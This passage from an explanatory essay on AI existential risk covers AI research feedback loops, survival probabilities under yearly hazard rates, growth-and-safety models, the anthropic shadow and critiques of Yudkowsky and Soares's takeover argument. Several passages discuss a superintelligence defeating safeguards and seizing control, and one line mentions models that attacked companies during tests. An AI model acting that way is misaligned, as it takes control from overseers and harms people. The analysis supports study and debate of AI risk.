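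The revenue loop is also slower than the laboratory loop, because companies need time to raise money and build data centres. Spending on AI can't keep growing faster than the economy for ever unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

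### Measurements that would settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues set out the data they would like AI companies to publish. The table pairs the most important gaps with evidence that could fill them.

| Unknown | Evidence so far | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Companies' own estimates, and their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers |
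| Research gained per point of capability | Staff surveys and counts of code | Trials that assign older and newer models to teams at random |
| Capability gained from better algorithms | The link between training compute and test scores | Tests of the same algorithms in small and large models |
| Whether computing power limits research | Inconclusive estimates | Trials that vary staff and computing power separately |

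A company could easily learn some of this by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the staff alone helped almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of computing power would be unlikely to stop the loop soon. Trials would give better answers, but they cost more, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to give half its teams an older model.

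Companies also have a reason to keep the answers secret. Estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, two of the things METR saw but could not publish, would show rivals what is worth copying. A company could instead let evaluators calculate the strength of the loop from private data and publish only the result, with its error range, every few months. The trend would matter more than any single figure, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in a year would be a warning even if both numbers were somewhat wrong.

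The most direct test would be to stop adding staff and computing power and see whether progress still sped up, but no leading company is likely to agree to this. A shortage of chips or electricity could serve as a rough test if evaluators had measured the pace of progress before the shortage began.

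## Is catastrophe certain, given enough time or enough capability?

People who call catastrophe inevitable usually make one of two arguments. The argument from time is that if every year carries some chance of disaster, disaster must eventually come. The argument from capability is that once AI is powerful enough, it will kill everyone, however events unfold. Either argument could be right without the other, and different evidence counts against each.

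### Adding up the yearly risks

If the hazard rate in a given year is *h*, a society gets through that year with probability 1 − *h*. To last *n* years it has to get through all of them, so its chance is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after a century and 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. A smaller constant hazard only slows the fall towards zero. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival reaches 37 per cent after a thousand years.

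A society therefore has a chance of surviving for ever only if its hazard falls fast enough for the yearly hazards to add up to a finite total, and no single year is certain to be fatal. For small hazards, the chance of surviving is close to *e*^(−total), where *e* is about 2.7, so a total of 0.5 gives about 61 per cent and a total of 3 gives about 5 per cent. The three societies in the table all start with a yearly hazard of 1 per cent.

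| Hazard rate | Survives 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1/100, then 1/101, 1/102 and so on | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Falls each year by a hundredth of its current level | 53% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

The second society gets safer every year, but catastrophe is still certain eventually, because the sum of its yearly hazards, 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 and so on, grows without limit. The third society's hazards add up to only 1, so it has a chance of surviving indefinitely. The two societies are hard to tell apart for the first century, so a long run of improvement is weak evidence about the distant future.

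A balancing loop can make permanent survival possible if it keeps cutting the hazard by a steady fraction. In aviation, the risk of dying on a flight halved every nine years for decades. If an annual hazard of 1 per cent kept falling at that rate indefinitely, it would add up to about 0.14 over all future years, and humanity would have an 87 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. But airlines improved by studying crashes, and nobody would be able to study the first existential catastrophe.

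The eventual certainty of catastrophe is alarming only if the annual risk is high. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the annual risk from natural dangers is below 1 in 870,000. If the risk stayed constant at 1 in 870,000, catastrophe would be certain eventually, but humanity would have about a 99 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

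### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows today's hazard rate, and allowing for that uncertainty gives a higher chance of long-term survival than assuming the average rate does. Suppose the rate is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 200 years is 82 per cent at the low rate and about 2 per cent at the high one, which averages 42 per cent. If the rate were known to be 1.05 per cent, the average of the two, the chance would be 12 per cent.

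The answers differ because a rate that is low this year will be low in every later year too. The risk in the first year is 1.05 per cent on either calculation, but each year of survival makes the low rate more likely to be the true one. A society that had lasted 200 years could be more than 97 per cent sure that its rate was the low one, and its best estimate of the annual risk would have dropped to about 0.14 per cent.

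A society whose rate really is 2 per cent still has only a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, however unsure its members are of that rate. Their uncertainty doesn't weaken the case for precautions. Halving the rate would raise the chance of lasting 200 years from 2 to 13 per cent in the bad case and from 82 to 90 per cent in the good one, so a precaution is worth about as much in both.

Under both constant rates, the probability of survival falls to zero over unlimited time. But anyone who gives the third path in the table even a 10 per cent chance must put the probability of permanent survival at 3.7 per cent or more. You can be certain of eventual catastrophe only if you are certain that the hazard is not following any path like the third.

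### Why a richer society might buy enough safety

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner asked when the hazard would fall fast enough. They first assume that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose people must pass through a stage of technology with a hazard of 1 per cent a year before they reach a safe one. If the stage lasts 50 years, their chance of surviving it is 61 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is 78 per cent. If progress stops halfway, catastrophe is certain eventually. If no safe stage lies ahead, the speed of progress makes no difference to whether catastrophe ever comes.

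That leaves open why a safe stage should exist at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, and they write the hazard rate as

*δ* = *cA*^*α* *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum they do consume. The rest is given up for precautions, including income lost by banning dangerous products. The exponent *α* measures how quickly technology adds danger, *β* measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it, and *c* is a constant.

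In the simulation, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard doubles. If they keep consuming what they did before, *x* halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², so it falls by half. Whenever *β* is greater than *α*, the hazard can fall in this way without anyone getting poorer.

Whether people pay for protection depends on a third number, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra pound falls by a factor of 2^*γ*, or about 2.8 if *γ* is 1.5. A poor society accepts new risks because it badly needs what the technology produces. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has a better future to lose, so it spends more on protection. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential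 risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas imply that, with a *γ* of 1.5 and technology growing at 2 per cent a year, consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 per cent a year and the hazard falls by 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve, but because it falls by a constant proportion each year, its total over all future time is finite. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe permanently. They chose several of the inputs to make the illustration clear, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

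### When growth doesn't buy enough

Small changes to the model can make catastrophe certain. If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, much like the second row of the table. If *γ* is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence puts *γ* above 1, which is reassuring, but that evidence comes from people's ordinary choices about work and money.

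Technology must also keep growing fast enough. If its growth slows from a steady percentage to a power of time, that power must be greater than five under the simulation's values. If *β* is no greater than *α*, extra spending on safety can't keep up with the danger, and people can survive only by giving up consumption altogether. In the first version, from 2019, Aschenbrenner warned that eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly gets harder.

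The biggest assumption is that one planner chooses the best policy for the whole world. This planner has no rivals, so nothing like Richardson's arms race can happen in the model. In a forum discussion of the 2019 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can make countries build dangerous technology however rich they are.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth makes eventual catastrophe certain. Suppose safety measures improve on their own timetable, so that *x* falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², and the hazard is *A* times *x*. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster technological growth helps if it also speeds up safety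 improvements, which this example assumes it does not.

They also consider dangers that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never doing them is safest. If running many at once makes each one riskier, speed increases the total. Good policy can shift the result back in favour of speed, but only to the extent that one precaution covers several experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases does this, but protective equipment in a single laboratory doesn't.

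Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all technology for ever, but a much weaker one against slowing one dangerous technology while safety research continues, which is what Amodei proposes for AI. The 2024 version says that holding back a dangerous technology and speeding up a protective one may work better than changing the pace of everything.

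### Is the danger only a phase?

If the hazard is high now and will be low later, humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that humanity's chance of surviving such a period depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of getting through two centuries, an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting through 50.

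Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting the danger to pass. People think risk is high today because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive still. Sagan and Ord hoped humanity would grow wiser, but they didn't explain why wisdom should grow so quickly or reduce the risk so sharply. Settlements on Mars might survive an asteroid that hit the Earth but would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Safety research can also increase risk, since anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

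Thorstad considered an early version of Aschenbrenner's model one of the better arguments that the danger will pass, but objected that the risk in it came from consumption, when most pessimists blame technology. That objection no longer applies to the 2024 model, in which technology itself is dangerous. His other objection, that countries tend to spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners, still stands. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people that cared only about its own citizens would not spend £1 on a precaution unless it prevented more than £20 of harm worldwide.

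In an online discussion, Thorstad added that the risk could drop and then flare up again, because more destructive technologies and reckless leaders will follow today's. If one flare-up each century carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and the years between were perfectly safe, humanity would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 centuries and no chance of lasting for ever. A safe future therefore needs institutions that can deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet, which is difficult for any balancing loop.

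These are reasons to doubt that a time of perils will end, but they don't prove that it won't. Thorstad also set aside one possibility that many pessimists take seriously. They think advanced AI could end the danger by giving some authority enough control to manage every other risk, though an authority that powerful would bring its own dangers.

### What survival so far can show

People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years without an existential catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one for that long would be 92 per cent if the annual risk were 0.1 per cent, but only 20 per cent if it were 2 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be 82 per cent confident in the lower one.

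Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom objected to this kind of reasoning in 2010. People can't find in their own past any event that would have prevented them from existing, so their records may make the worst disasters look rarer than they are. The three called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Taken to its limit, the objection implies that survival so far is no evidence at all about the risk, because anyone able to ask the question would belong to a species that had survived.

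Critics think this goes too far. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie, every expert marksman in a firing squad misses the prisoner. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk in the way its proponents claim.

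If 1,000 worlds faced each of the two hazard rates, about 923 of the safer worlds and 199 of the more dangerous ones would survive 80 years. Someone who knows only that their world has survived should therefore consider the lower rate more than four times as likely as the higher one. The anthropic shadow does not seem to change this calculation, although philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

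Even on the critics' view, 80 years is a short record. An annual hazard of 1 per cent would have left a 45 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long. The record also covers only the dangers that existed at the time, so it can't put an upper limit on the risk from an AI system that nobody has built. Smaller disasters and near misses are more useful evidence, because people survive to record them. The false alarm over Tampa in 1962 is evidence about the risk of nuclear war whether or not one accepts the anthropic shadow argument.

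### Many paths to one end

The argument from capability doesn't depend on a long period of time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and understanding at all like today's, every person on Earth will die. By superintelligence they mean AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

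They argue that developers train a modern AI system until it behaves well, rather than designing its goals line by line, so it may end up with a goal that merely accompanied good behaviour during training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to interfere, so they conclude that a superintelligence would come into conflict with people and win. Gradual disempowerment requires no such conflict, but it is also a claim that several routes lead to the same outcome.

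Developers would also have only one attempt. Goodin raised the same objection to nuclear power, but here the machine may also be trying to defeat the safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can learn from weaker systems, but think a method could work on all of those and still fail on the first one strong enough to take over. Their supplement to the book, *Resources for Chapter 10*, attributes the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence to basic features of the problem.

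Another supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, replies to the obvious objection in its title by arguing that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps towards it are not. Its example is the chess program Stockfish. A person playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good, but can easily predict that it will win. The book makes a similar point about an ice cube in hot water, which everybody knows will melt even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go.

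Both examples are sound, and a room with a good thermostat is similar, since it reaches the same temperature whether it starts hot or cold. A forecast of where a system will end up can be justified even if we don't know how it will get there.

The chess example supports only half of the conclusion, however. Spectators know that Stockfish is playing to win, because its programmers built it to. A superintelligence might be equally good at reaching its goal, but people would also have to know that the goal left no room for them. The ice cube analogy has a different problem. Physicists can count the arrangements of molecules and show that nearly all of them are liquid, but nobody has an agreed way of counting possible goals, and developers are not picking one at random. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, likes the approach but complains that the comparison with physics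 implies nearly as much confidence as people have in a natural law.

There is also some evidence that the path to superintelligence affects the risk. *The Problem*, an article from the institute that Soares leads, makes much the same case as the book. One commenter on the article argued that three years of work with AI systems of nearly human ability, before anyone had a superintelligence, would make a takeover look about three times less likely. If that is roughly right, the outcome depends on how quickly AI research accelerates, and the strength of that feedback loop is unknown.

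Reviewers disagreed about how much the book had proved. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it offered little evidence for the claim in its title, though they founded an AI company and have a stake in the answer. Kraus (2025) concluded that *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Even sympathetic readers had reservations. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book while being much less certain of its main premise, and a favourable *Book Review* inserts the word "probably" before "dies".

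Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of the scenario as a whole, but not of every step in it. For example, the models that attacked real companies during tests are evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but they are very weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity.

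Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that everyone will die is conditional on someone building a superintelligence. They write that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless", because people can still decide not to build one. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance of its being built with current methods, and a 95 per cent chance that everyone would die if it was, would put the overall risk at about 48 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book to lower the chance that a superintelligence is built with current methods.

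### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive for the next few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice as failures to survive. Most writers on the subject instead describe how AI might destroy humanity, which invites readers to look for flaws in the story. Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped to devise the argument about the falling climber.

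There are four main stories about how humanity could survive AI, each with a weakness. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy us because the science is too hard, but researchers may well solve it within a few thousand years. Humanity may ban AI that powerful, but every country and company would be tempted to keep developing it. Powerful AI may have goals that give it no reason to destroy us, but it would still compete with people for resources and control. Finally, people may detect and disable any dangerous system, but they would have to keep doing so almost perfectly.

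Humanity dies only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of four chances of failure. The table gives some of the combinations Cappelen and colleagues consider. Each percentage is the chance that a story comes true if the ones to its left have failed.

| | Science too hard | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
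| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts goals most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure for destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ only ninefold on each story. Someone unsure whether each chance is 5 or 25 per cent gets a range of 32 to 81 per cent. (The paper gives 24 per cent for the lower end, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

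Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. They argue that anyone who gives the first two stories an 80 per cent chance between them must give the other two at least 75 per cent to keep the risk below 5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, and the argument is a challenge to people who dismiss the danger without saying how it will be avoided. But the probabilities are judgements, and a reader who finds 75 per cent reasonable can accept the argument without being very worried.

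How someone divides up the problem also affects the estimated risk. Adding a fifth survival story with an even chance of coming true would cut the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25 to about 3 per cent. Writers who instead list the steps that must all happen before AI destroys humanity get lower estimates the more steps they list.

A worse mistake would be to treat the four stories as independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be an easy one, where each story has a 90 per cent chance of coming true, or a hard one, where each has a 10 per cent chance. Every story then has a 50 per cent chance overall. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives a 6.25 per cent risk that all four fail, but the true risk is the average of 0.01 and 65.6 per cent, or about 33 per cent. If the first story failed, that would be strong evidence of a hard world, and the second story's chance should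 drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues correctly ask for the chance of each story given that the earlier ones have failed, but people filling in the numbers may forget to lower the later ones.

The argument about time applies again in the fourth story. If detection had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, humanity would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to average about 1 in 28,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could keep the risk that low, for the same reasons as in the climbing argument. They are right that a fixed failure rate would be fatal over so long a time. But the rate could fall if each lapse made the next one less likely, through a balancing loop that has worked well in aviation but badly under nuclear secrecy.

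### What a wide range of outcomes proves

Uncertainty about the strength of the loops does not by itself show that catastrophe is not inevitable, although people who think the outcome is open often argue that it does. A constant hazard could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 5 per cent a year, a 500-fold range, and every value would make catastrophe certain given enough time. Any feedback factor between 1.1 and 3 produces a runaway until something else intervenes. Roe and Baker's estimates of warming ran from 2 to more than 12°C, and even the lowest implied that the planet would change.

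The inference also requires that some plausible values lead to survival and others to catastrophe. The rough estimates for the AI research loop meet this condition, because they run from 0.28 to 1.18 and self-sustaining acceleration starts at 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model meets it too, because plausible values of *γ* fall on both sides of 1. Where the condition holds, we can't be certain of either survival or catastrophe.

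Yudkowsky and Soares would deny the premise for superintelligence. They can accept that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or which company will build superintelligence first, and still argue that every plausible answer leads to catastrophe. To refute them, a critic has to describe at least one plausible path on which people build a superintelligence and survive, because listing more unknowns isn't enough. The last two survival stories attempt this, while the first two describe worlds in which nobody builds one, so the condition in the book's title is never met.

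One such path is enough to show that catastrophe isn't certain, but it doesn't make survival likely. Three people might agree that a loop's strength lies between 0.8 and 1.2 but disagree about the chance of a runaway. Someone who thinks every value in that range is equally likely will put the chance at 50 per cent. Someone with good evidence that the strength is close to 0.9 might put it at 5 per cent, and someone with equally good evidence for 1.1 might put it at 95 per cent.
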